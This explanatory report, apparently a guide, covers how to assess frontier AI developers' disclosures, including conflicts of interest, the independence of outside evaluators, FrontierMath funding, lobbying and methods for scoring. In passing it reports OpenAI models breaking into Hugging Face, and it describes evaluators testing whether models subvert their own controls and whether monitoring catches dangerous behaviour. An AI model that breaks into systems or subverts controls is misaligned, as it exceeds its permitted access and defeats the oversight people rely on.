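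WIRED reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had declined to provide its conflict-of-interest policy, although earlier tax returns had said it was available on request. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy. According to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee, the board had also set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts, but OpenAI disclosed no details. Outsiders can therefore verify that a policy exists but can't tell whether it required Altman to stay out of early discussions with Helion.

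In its 2024 return, OpenAI's non-profit also answered "No" when asked whether it did business with its officers, their families or companies they control. This doesn't contradict the list shown in court, because the question covers only the non-profit, which had one employee and spent $7.8 million that year. OpenAI's commercial business belongs to for-profit companies below it. The form also counts a company as controlled only at 35% ownership, and Altman's stake in Helion is roughly a third, so his shareholding alone probably wouldn't have required a "Yes" even if the non-profit had signed the Helion agreement itself.

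ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects the non-profit's tax returns, flags reported conflict-of-interest transactions only for 2016 and 2017. The lack of flags from 2019 on doesn't show that the conflicts ended, because OpenAI had moved its main operations into a for-profit subsidiary, whose deals the returns don't cover. The missing flag for 2018 is better evidence that there were no such transactions, since the non-profit still spent $51.5 million that year.

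Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, under penalty of perjury. Chief executives commonly sign these returns, but his signature isn't an independent check on his own interests. The information also arrives late, as he signed nearly 11 months after the end of the year it describes.

### What came out in other ways

OpenAI did not volunteer most of the useful detail. Musk's lawsuit produced the list of holdings and Altman's explanation of his recusals. The press reported the proposed $500 million investment in Helion and said it had unnerved some OpenAI employees. The Reddit stake was known earlier because Reddit had to report its large shareholders when it went public. A business partner's filings are therefore worth searching when the developer is private.

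The congressional letter adds less evidence than its official source suggests. The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May to ask for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. The letter's footnotes on his investments cite Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, so counting the letter and the articles separately counts the same evidence twice. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's listing documents. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* quotes one of them, Montana's Austin Knudsen, on his "serious concerns" about OpenAI's leadership. Both letters contain questions or allegations rather than findings.

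A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. The verdict doesn't show that every recusal was adequate, because the jury wasn't auditing OpenAI's policy. An assessor can treat the holdings and the testimony as evidence, but should label Musk's accusations of self-dealing as allegations and record the verdict beside them.

OpenAI's S-1 should eventually describe many of these dealings. Until it is public, Altman will probably look more conflicted than executives at other private developers, partly because a court made his holdings public. Another executive's entry may be blank just because no lawsuit has forced disclosure.

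### Who pays the evaluators

An outside evaluator is useful because it has no stake in the result, but its contract is usually with the developer. The developer may choose it, pay it, control what it can see and approve what it publishes. Each of these needs a separate check, because an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access.

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still needs access to the next model, which a company could refuse after a harsh report. OpenAI has said that it offers outside testers payment or credits, and that payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents a crude form of bias, but testers can still hope for repeat work. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed OpenAI about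 its o3 model, the company named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers. METR and Apollo are working with OpenAI again in 2026.

Publication rights can matter more than money. OpenAI had the right to block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information. Before METR wrote the public report, it wrote each developer a private one, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. Companies would probably share much less without some control over publication, but readers need to know whether a company could remove only trade secrets or also embarrassing facts.

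Some evaluators also sell products. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, and Goodfire sells tools for studying how models work internally. A developer that hires either firm as an assessor could also become its customer. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round. Both kinds of tie belong in a disclosure next to the results, though they don't show that either firm has biased its findings.

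### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch released in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the first versions of Epoch's paper didn't mention this. Epoch added an acknowledgement on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing funding, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the lab. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

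The case involves two separate duties to disclose. Readers needed to know that the company reporting a record score had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. Contributors needed to know earlier, before deciding whether to write problems for a developer. Disclosure on the day of the score partly met the duty to readers but came too late for the contributors.

Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the results. The separate set is a much better safeguard, because it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise. When Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between that and the score OpenAI reported doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the model version, the computing power and the problem set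 had all changed.

### The embedded evaluators

Testing a finished model can miss problems that arise during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

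On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines information from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and announcements by Apollo and Transluce.

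| Evaluator | What it assesses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls; six people for four months | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough; six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether its monitoring catches it | Less extensive than METR's own proposal; scope of the monitoring review still under discussion |
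| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most informative because they let it explain its limits publicly, a right it says it negotiated in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to the details Mowshowitz quotes, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. This is weaker than full publication, since outsiders may be unable to retrace Apollo's reasoning, but much better than a veto that readers aren't told about, because they at least learn that something is missing.

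The rules on talking to staff are harder to defend. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI has good reason to protect its code and security from people who may also work with competitors, but a confidentiality agreement could do that without OpenAI choosing the interviewees. Staff may also be wary of volunteering information. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı* relays a Wall Street Journal report on three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an AI safety company. They wrote to members of OpenAI's board calling for independent safety audits. A spokesman said OpenAI fully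 agreed with their recommendations.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as giving much more restricted access than Altman promised. According to Head Topics' repost of the story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

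OpenAI is giving outsiders more than they usually get before a release, including training data and intermediate versions of models, but it still has not delivered employee-level access. An assessor should give it credit for the signed terms, not for the September pledge, and should compare Anthropic's pledge with its contracts in the same way.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally restrict moves between an evaluator and the company it assesses. The value of these rules depends on how long the cool-off periods last, whom they bind and whether the disclosures are public. Transluce, whose terms appear in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, has also published its own policy on independence and transparency, so readers can compare its conduct with a standard that OpenAI didn't write.

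### Independence tests in law

Transparency reports under California's SB 53 must cover the role of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't define an independent evaluator. A company can therefore comply by naming a firm that it pays, supplies with data and could hire again. For the audits that Illinois will require, a reader should check the enacted text for limits on an auditor's financial ties to the developer and other work for it.

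New York City's rules on automated hiring tools include a test of auditor independence. An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if it has an employment relationship with the vendor or the employer during the audit, or if it has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules don't apply to frontier models, but an assessor can borrow the test. Goodfire would have difficulty passing, because its work at OpenAI includes helping to debug and improve the models it examines. That work may be very useful for safety, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

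### The graders' own interests

The people who score developers have interests too. The 2025 transparency index includes a notice that one of its authors joined Google after the scores were final, so the author wasn't a Google employee while the scores could still change. A fuller notice would also cover when the job talks began and whether the author had worked on Google's score.

The double scoring by Wan and colleagues and the published company reports are stronger safeguards. Anyone who suspects that the scoring favoured Google can rescore its report. Any bias that rescoring doesn't reveal would have to be in the choice of indicators, which apply equally to every company.

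The Future of Life Institute has a more open interest, because it campaigns on the industry it grades. It published a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers for the July 2026 index, signed both. In the index, the institute also advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to "align public-policy positions" with their safety commitments, so companies' politics affect at least some of its judgements.

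Low grades help a campaign for stricter rules, so readers should be more cautious about the absolute grades than about the ranking. A wish to make the industry look unsafe would lower every company's grade without changing the ranking, unless reviewers also favoured companies that share the institute's politics. Donors could also bias the results, but the case of xAI is some evidence against this. Its owner, Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, yet xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the July index.

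The institute's main safeguard is its outside panel, whose members give written reasons for their grades. But the institute chooses the panel, and one reviewer can change a company's grade. If all seven reviewers count equally, one who graded Anthropic a third of a letter higher throughout would have raised its average by about 0.05 points, turning its C+ into a B-. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without names, so that others could check whether the result holds without any one reviewer. Its web page gives the reviewers' biographies, but a declaration of their shareholdings, consulting fees and research funding would be more useful.

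Critics should meet the same standard. Mother Jones ends its article on OpenAI's assessors by disclosing that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers may discount the article's tone for that reason, but they can still check its main claims against the terms that Apollo and Transluce published.

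## Deciding which categories can share a scale

A single score for system cards, lobbying reports and lists of executives' shareholdings can hide large differences in how much a company discloses about each. Meta scored 97.1% for political disclosure in the 2025 CPA-Zicklin Index and, a month later, 31 out of 100 for disclosure about its models in the index by Wan and colleagues. The average, 64, describes neither kind of disclosure accurately. Of the four companies in both indexes, only IBM did well in both. It scored 95 on models, and the Center for Political Accountability lists it among the companies that ban all election spending.

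### Five tests

Two categories can share criteria if they give similar answers to five questions.

Whether an assessor can tell complete disclosure from partial depends on how often a payment or interest would leave a record. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a company gave money to a political group. If the public record shows 95% of such gifts and has no entry for the company, the chance falls to (0.4 × 0.05) / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6), or about 3%. If the group never names its donors, the chance stays at 40%, because the record would look the same whether or not the company gave.

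**Does the law require disclosure in each category?** Companies must report their lobbying but not their gifts to think tanks and non-profits (Mullins, 2025, *Corporations Are Doing Better Than You Might Think At Disclosing Political Spending*). Giving equal credit for compulsory and voluntary disclosure would reward some companies just for obeying the law.

Whether categories can share a scale depends partly on whether they use the same unit. A system card describes a model, a lobbying report covers a company, and a conflict of interest involves a person. A company with more executives will usually have more interests to declare, even if it handles them well.

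Whether more disclosure is better depends on the category. More detail about a bill that a developer lobbied on helps readers and harms almost nobody, but more detail about how a model helped a tester design a weapon could be dangerous.

Categories differ in how easily an outsider can check a company's statements. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model's weights, but almost nobody can check its statement that it made no secret gifts.

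| Category | Complete or partial? | Same duty? | Unit | More always better? | Can outsiders check? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Clear, with a fixed list | Mostly voluntary; some EU duties | Model | Mostly | In part | It can share questions about method with safety tests, because both describe a model. |
| Safety-test results | Unclear; unreported tests leave no trace | Only large developers in some places | Model | No | Rarely | It can't share a scale for detail with any other category, because some details help attackers. |
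| Lobbying | Fairly clear for reported spending | Yes, for companies with their own federal lobbyists | Company | Mostly | In part | It can share questions about policy and reporting with election spending, because companies control both. |
| Election spending | Clear for super PACs, unclear for 501(c)(4) groups | No; it depends on the channel | Company or person | Mostly | In part | It needs two entries, because only some of the money leaves a public record. |
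| Accounts | Clear, under accounting rules | No; mainly listed companies | Corporate group | Mostly | Auditors can | It needs its own scale, because private developers have no duty to publish accounts. |
| Conflicts of interest | Unclear | No; mainly listed companies | Person | Only for relevant interests | Rarely | It can be scored only for procedure, because a hidden conflict looks like none. |

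Equal scores can mean different things even when the categories pass the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each for their commitments to share evaluation results. OpenAI committed to publish factors relevant to its decisions on major releases. Microsoft committed to publish its models' capabilities and limitations, and seemed to share substantial detail about its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum. To learn what either company would publish, a reader would still have to read its commitments.

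### Nothing to disclose

A company that spends nothing on elections has no payments to list. The scoring guidelines in the Center for Political Accountability's *The 2019 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2019) give such a company full marks on most questions, but only if it has published a clear ban on election spending. To earn every point, it also needs a detailed policy, a board committee that reviews the policy and a statement on compliance. In 2025 six companies in the Russell 1000 but outside the S&P 500 banned all election spending, and they scored between 95.7% and 100%.

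Requiring a published ban is sensible, because anyone who finds a payment can then show that the company broke its own rule. But giving full marks for a ban makes a company with nothing to report look as open as one that reports every payment.

The White House study by Wang and colleagues has the same problem. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, their best result on any of the eight commitments. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, and the other eight got full marks because the commitment didn't apply to them. But on securing model weights, the study applied the same rule to every company, so even those that largely don't develop models got a zero if there was no evidence.

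If a company bans political payments, scorers should credit the ban once, as a policy, and mark the questions about payments "not applicable" and leave them out of the total. If a company has no ban and no known payments, they should mark those questions "unknown", because the company may have made payments it didn't disclose.

### A gift that leaves no record

In 2025, half of the S&P 500 companies in the index neither disclosed anything about gifts to 501(c)(4) groups nor ruled such gifts out. Some of them may have given millions and others nothing. It is fair to score these companies zero for disclosure, but nobody can use that score to estimate how much they gave.

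Anthropic's announcements about Public First Action show that it was open about those gifts, but not that it made no others. In his foreword to the 2025 index, John Coates of Harvard Law School writes that companies' visible and hidden political activities tend to go together. A company with a PAC, for example, is more likely to employ lobbyists and to fund politically active trade groups. Visible spending is therefore a reason to search harder for undisclosed gifts, but it isn't evidence of any particular one.

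Questions about what the recipient did with the money can also reward a company for restricting how its money is used rather than disclosing it. Inside Political Law's *New Report Adds Pressure for Public Companies to Voluntarily Disclose Political Spending* (2015) found that the few companies with points for disclosing their trade associations' payments had typically earned them by barring the associations from using company money for politics. Such a ban is worth having, but it doesn't show where the association's money went. An assessor can record each type of gift as "disclosed", "ruled out in writing" or "unknown", and leave "unknown" unscored.

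### An undeclared conflict

An executive with no outside interests and one who hides them both leave the disclosure blank. If the company publishes a dated statement that every director and officer has declared their interests, and names the body that checked them, readers at least know that someone reviewed the declarations. A court or a reporter could also later prove the statement false.

Deducting points for each declared conflict would punish honesty. If a scorer deducted a point because the transparency index disclosed an author's move to Google, the index's team would rank below a team that did not disclose the same move. Conflicts belong in a separate list, with their size and the decisions they could affect.

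### A result the company rightly withheld

A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might produce instructions that nobody should publish. If a scorer gives points for detail, a company that withholds those instructions scores lower than one that publishes them.

Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with the commitment to secure model weights. But at least one company met each part of that commitment, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much added risk. Likewise, if several developers publish the number of attempts and the threshold for a type of safety test, a company that withholds both needs a better reason than "safety". The comparison isn't conclusive, because the developers that published might have been careless.

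A company can also give the full result to a narrower audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 77%, because it had committed to give summaries to the public and to share results with government bodies, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind, which scored 43%, aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing results. Outsiders usually can't check what an authority received, so disclosure to authorities deserves its own entry. An assessor can score the public part on whether it states which test the company ran, whether the model crossed the threshold, what the company left out and why, and who outside the company saw the rest.

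### A full account of a bad test

If a developer published every prompt, score and setting of a safety test that was far too easy, it would deserve full marks for disclosure, because those details would let others see the problem, but poor marks for safety testing. A single score can't show both judgements, and an average would make the developer look mediocre at both.

Disclosure can still help with the second judgement if it covers the company's reasoning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for openness about safety cases, the arguments developers use to assess a model's risk, because they show how developers justify their decisions. An expert can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that a model that fails a written exam couldn't help in a laboratory. Experts still have to judge whether the argument is good, and their verdict belongs in a separate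 column under their names.

### The questions that transfer

Four questions work in every category because they concern how a company manages its disclosures, not what it discloses.

| Question | Models and safety tests | Lobbying and elections | Accounts and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dated public policy? | Safety framework | Policy on political spending | Conflict-of-interest policy |
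| Is there a named responsible body? | Group that reviews models before release | Board committee that reviews spending | Audit committee |
| Is there a regular report? | System card for each new flagship model | List of payments every six or twelve months | Periodic accounts, yearly declarations of interests |
| Is there a correction record? | Dated list of edits | Amended reports | Amended filings |

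Each answer concerns the company as a whole, and an outsider can check it with a link and a date. Existing indexes contain versions of most of these questions. Under the Center for Political Accountability's 2019 scoring key, a detailed policy earned six points, a report every six months earned four, and an archive of past reports earned four. Wan and colleagues' indicators include whether a company has a body that reviews core issues before release and whether it publishes a log of changes to the model. Corrections get less attention, and none of the 24 political indicators covers them. If a company quietly replaces a wrong figure, readers can't tell which version they relied on.

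These questions have two weaknesses. The law already determines some of the answers for listed companies, so an assessor should mark which answers are compulsory and compare companies mainly on the rest. A company can also publish a policy and ignore it. In 2025 the Center named five S&P 500 companies, including Match Group and MGM Resorts, that had once agreed with shareholders to disclose their political spending but had published none of it for 2024. An assessor should therefore give credit for a regular report only if the company has published the latest one.

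Other questions can't be applied across categories. Spending $2 million on lobbying, spending $2 million on computing power and holding $2 million in shares aren't equal in any way that matters to an assessor. Judging whether a safety test is adequate takes technical judgement that a lobbying report doesn't require. Nobody outside a company can certify that it has listed all its hidden political gifts or that its executives have no undeclared conflicts of interest, so a score on either would be a guess.

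### Whether disclosure predicts conduct

High scores would be more useful if they showed which companies behave well, but the evidence that they do is thin, and much of it comes from single cases.

AT&T scored 75.7% for political disclosure in 2018, when the S&P 500 average was 44.1%, and 97.1% in 2019. The Center attributes the improvement to pressure from shareholders and to a scandal over AT&T's payments to a shell company connected to Donald Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen. A high score can therefore be a response to bad publicity rather than a sign of good conduct. General Electric rose from 80.0% to the same 97.1% that year after talks with shareholders, without a similar scandal.

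*2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2025) reports that companies at the launch of the 2025 index described how adopting disclosure policies had changed their approach to political spending. These were top scorers who had come to collect certificates, so their testimony is weak evidence about other companies. The Center itself claims less, stating that the index "does not make a value judgment on a company's political spending" (quoted in Mondaq's *Political Spending Transparency from Russell 1000 Companies*).

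Disclosure can also change while conduct stays much the same. Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings in dramatic one-year slide* (2026) reports that the number of Fortune 500 companies submitting their policies to the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's workplace index fell from 377 to 131 in a year. The foundation said this didn't necessarily mean that companies had abandoned the policies, and 1792 Exchange, a conservative critic of the index, also said that some of the policies remained in place. If both are right, using participation to measure conduct would greatly overstate how much conduct changed.

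Some scores predict conduct poorly because of how scorers award points. Wang and colleagues credited companies for steps in line with a commitment even if the companies also acted against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the study notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

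Testing whether scores predict conduct is also harder for frontier developers, because the evidence about their conduct depends partly on what they disclose. OpenAI came first in that study, which used documents up to the end of 2024, and about a year and a half later its models broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't necessarily mean the score failed as a prediction, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have disclosed most about such incidents, and developers with worse records may have disclosed nothing. A fair test would compare scores with later conduct that others had established, such as court findings or break-ins that the victims detected. It would also need more companies. With the 13 in the transparency index, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship.

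### The dispute over single grades

Supporters of a single grade point out that few people will read six separate assessments. Charles et al. (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, accept that such figures simplify reality but value them for focusing policy debates. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a similar view among "aggregators", who believe that a single summary figure can capture something real and also attracts the press and policymakers. Expert graders can also weigh things that have no common unit. A panel such as the Future of Life Institute's can decide that a missing safety framework matters more than a missing list of trade associations. If nobody publishes a grade, many readers will judge developers by the most recent scandal they heard about.

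The objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) come close to conceding this, because they use a definition of composite indicators in which the parts have "no common meaningful unit of measurement" and there is no obvious way to weight them. The OECD adds that a composite can disguise serious failings in one area if its construction isn't transparent. A frontier developer's strong system card could make up for hidden political money, which might not lower the grade at all because the graders wouldn't know about it.

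Experts may also agree less than a single grade suggests. The two scorers in the White House study gave the same initial answer to yes-or-no questions in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Deciding how heavily to weigh a good safety report against a secret donation is much harder than most of those questions.

Graders could stop strong categories from offsetting weak ones by capping a company's overall grade at its lowest category grade. But a cap would make companies' unequal disclosure duties matter more. OpenAI's grade would depend on accounts it has no duty to publish, and any company's grade could depend on conflicts that nobody can see.

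People who oppose an overall grade can still rank developers. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did, and more, with two exceptions: OpenAI's reward programme for people who report flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, so Anthropic must have earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed. Anthropic would rank higher under almost any reasonable weighting of those indicators, and reaching that result doesn't require deciding how much a political donation should count.

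A grade makes sense within a category, where companies answer the same questions about the same kind of thing. The case for a single grade across all six categories is weak, because it would combine facts, legal duties and blanks that nobody can interpret. A one-page profile with a line for each category is nearly as quick to read as a single grade. Anyone who must have one number can count the answers to the four shared questions, as long as they label the total "disclosure procedures" and not "transparency" or "safety".

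## Scoring and comparing companies

A score for a company's disclosures is worth publishing only if someone else could repeat the work and get nearly the same result. That takes seven steps: fixing the date and unit, writing the indicators, marking which ones the law requires, archiving the evidence, having two people score separately, letting the companies reply, and publishing every item. The order matters because a scorer who changes the rules after seeing the results can unintentionally favour a company.

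### Setting the rules and gathering the evidence

What a company has to disclose can differ from one cut-off date to another. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective that day. A profile dated 25 October would mark Anthropic's accounts as voluntary and unpublished, while one dated 4 December would mark them as compelled and published.

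The unit is what the score describes. For models and safety tests, this is usually a company's flagship model, but people can disagree about which one that is. For the 2025 transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports chose their flagship with the scoring team. According to Wan and colleagues, the choice depended on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. A simpler rule is to take the most capable model that anyone can buy on the cut-off date. The assessor should also have a rule for restricted models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users. For lobbying and accounts, the unit is a list of legal entities that the assessor fixes in advance.

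The next step is to write indicators that a stranger could apply. Each should cover a narrow, checkable disclosure and give an example of an answer that fails. "Is the company open about safety?" is a bad indicator because two sensible people could read the same system card and disagree about the answer. One way to test a draft indicator is to give it to someone outside the project, along with three companies' documents. If they have to ask what a word means, the indicator needs rewriting.

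| Category | Sample indicator | What earns a yes | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Does the company disclose the compute used in its flagship model's final training run? | A figure to at least one significant digit, and how the company measured it | "Large-scale compute", or an outsider's estimate |
| Safety tests | For every safety test in the newest system card, does the company state the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure? | Both facts for every test | Both facts for some tests |
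| Lobbying | Has the company published a dated position on every bill in its latest LD-2 report? | Support, opposition or the change it wants, for each bill | Support for "sensible regulation" |
| Election spending | Has the company listed all its gifts to 501(c)(4) groups in the past 12 months? | Recipient, date and amount of each gift, and a statement that the list is complete; or a statement that it made none | An announcement of one gift |
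| Accounts | Has the company published audited accounts for its latest completed financial year for which accounts are due? | Full accounts with the auditor's opinion | A run rate or a leaked figure |
| Conflicts of interest | Has the company published its rule on when an executive must step aside from a decision? | The text of the rule, and who applies it | A statement that a policy exists |

Two of these indicators use the word "every", so one counterexample is enough to fail them. This makes them strict but quick to apply. The prompt-injection test in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is enough to fail the safety-test indicator, because the card gives neither the number of attacks nor a threshold for that test. An assessor who wants to give partial credit can split an indicator into two yes-or-no questions, which is easier to repeat than letting each scorer decide what deserves half a point.

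Before scoring, the assessor marks each indicator as compelled, voluntary or not applicable for each company, and notes the law and the date it took effect. The accounts indicator is compelled for Anthropic and voluntary for OpenAI. The lobbying indicator is voluntary for both, because the law requires them to list the bills they lobby on but not to state a position. The assessor must document the reason for marking an indicator "not applicable", for example that a company has no in-house or outside lobbyists and so does not appear in any LD-2 report.

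The CPA-Zicklin Index of political disclosure shows why "not applicable" needs its own label. The Center for Political Accountability tracks a core group of companies that have been in the index since 2015. In 2025, 205 of them had a board committee that reviewed payments to trade associations and non-profits, three fewer than in 2024. Over the same year, five more companies got full credit automatically because they restrict such payments. Someone who saw only one of these changes would think oversight had weakened or improved, depending on which one they saw.

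The assessor then saves a dated copy of each document and the exact passage behind each answer. Each document should be the original, because press summaries leave things out and sometimes get them wrong. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists copyright among the subjects of OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying, but Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) covers the same report and doesn't mention copyright. Dina attributes Anthropic's $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026 largely to the cost of computing power, but Hindustan Times explains that most of the loss was the accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

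### Two scorers and Cohen's kappa

Two people then score every item without seeing each other's answers. Hiding last year's scores from them also helps. The Center for Political Accountability scores companies without regard to their previous results, which stops an old mistake from carrying over.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the scorers gave the same answer. For the 2025 transparency index it was 89.4%, with 138 disagreements over 1,300 items, up from 85.3% in 2024. But raw agreement looks better than it is, because two people who answered at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

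kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people score 100 items with these results.

| | Second scorer: yes | Second scorer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: yes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| First scorer: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The two scorers agree on 35 + 50 = 85 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.85. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance if each gave the same share of yeses but assigned them at random. Both would say yes on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the items and no on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, for a total of 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.34 / 0.49, or about 0.69, which means the scorers achieved about 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means they did no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything.

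Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are often called "substantial" agreement, but those cut-offs are arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 items, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.84.

Kappa for the transparency index can be estimated from its published figures. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average after companies replied, so the average beforehand was about 31 out of 100. If both scorers said yes 31% of the time, expected agreement was 0.31² + 0.69², or about 0.57, and kappa was about 0.75. The study of voluntary commitments to the White House had lower raw agreement, at 75.6%. If its two scorers said yes equally often, expected agreement was at least 0.5, so kappa was at most about 0.51.

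Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the items for a company that got a yes on only 14%, kappa would be about 0.56, because two people who mostly answer no will agree on most items by chance. Calculating kappa across all the companies is fairer than comparing one company's figure with another's.

A high kappa shows that two people applied the rules the same way, but not that the rules measure anything useful. The list of disagreements is more helpful than kappa for improving the rules. If most of the 15 disagreements in the example concerned the same two indicators, those two need rewriting. Only the second scorer said yes in 10 of the disagreements and only the first in five, so the second may be more lenient, though two equally lenient scorers would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

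The scorers then discuss their disagreements and settle on an answer, keeping both original scores on record. The published kappa should be calculated from those original scores, because the scorers agree on everything after the discussion.

### Replies and publication

Each company then gets its draft scores, the evidence behind them and the same deadline to reply. The company can correct mistakes, such as both scorers overlooking a policy page. It can also cite unpublished information, but this should count only if the company publishes it by the deadline.

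If a company's reply persuades the assessor to read an indicator more generously, the assessor must apply that reading to every company, including those that didn't reply. Wan and colleagues changed a small number of scores to keep their criteria consistent in this way.

The last step is to publish the answer to every item, along with the passage that supports it, both original scores and any change made after the company replied. Readers who disagree with the weights can then calculate their own totals. Companies can also challenge specific answers, which is more productive than disputing a grade.

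### One set of answers, three rankings

Suppose an assessor scores two firms on ten technical and five political indicators. Firm A meets nine technical indicators and one political indicator. Firm B meets five technical indicators and four political ones.

The obvious method is to pool all 15 indicators. Firm A meets 10 (9 + 1), or 67%, and firm B meets 9 (5 + 4), or 60%, so A scores higher.

The assessor could instead give the two subjects equal weight by averaging the percentages. Firm A scores 90% on technical disclosure and 20% on political disclosure, an average of 55%. Firm B scores 50% and 80%, an average of 65%, so B now leads.

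Now suppose the law requires firm B, but not firm A, to make three of the political disclosures, and B makes all three. Two political indicators remain voluntary for both firms, and each firm meets one of them, scoring 50%. If the technical indicators are all voluntary, firm A leads again on voluntary disclosure, with an average of (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% against firm B's (50 + 50) / 2 = 50%.

| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Question it answers |
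|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 15 indicators | 67% | 60% | Which firm met more of the items on this list? |
| Weight the two subjects equally | 55% | 65% | Which firm discloses more if both subjects matter equally? |
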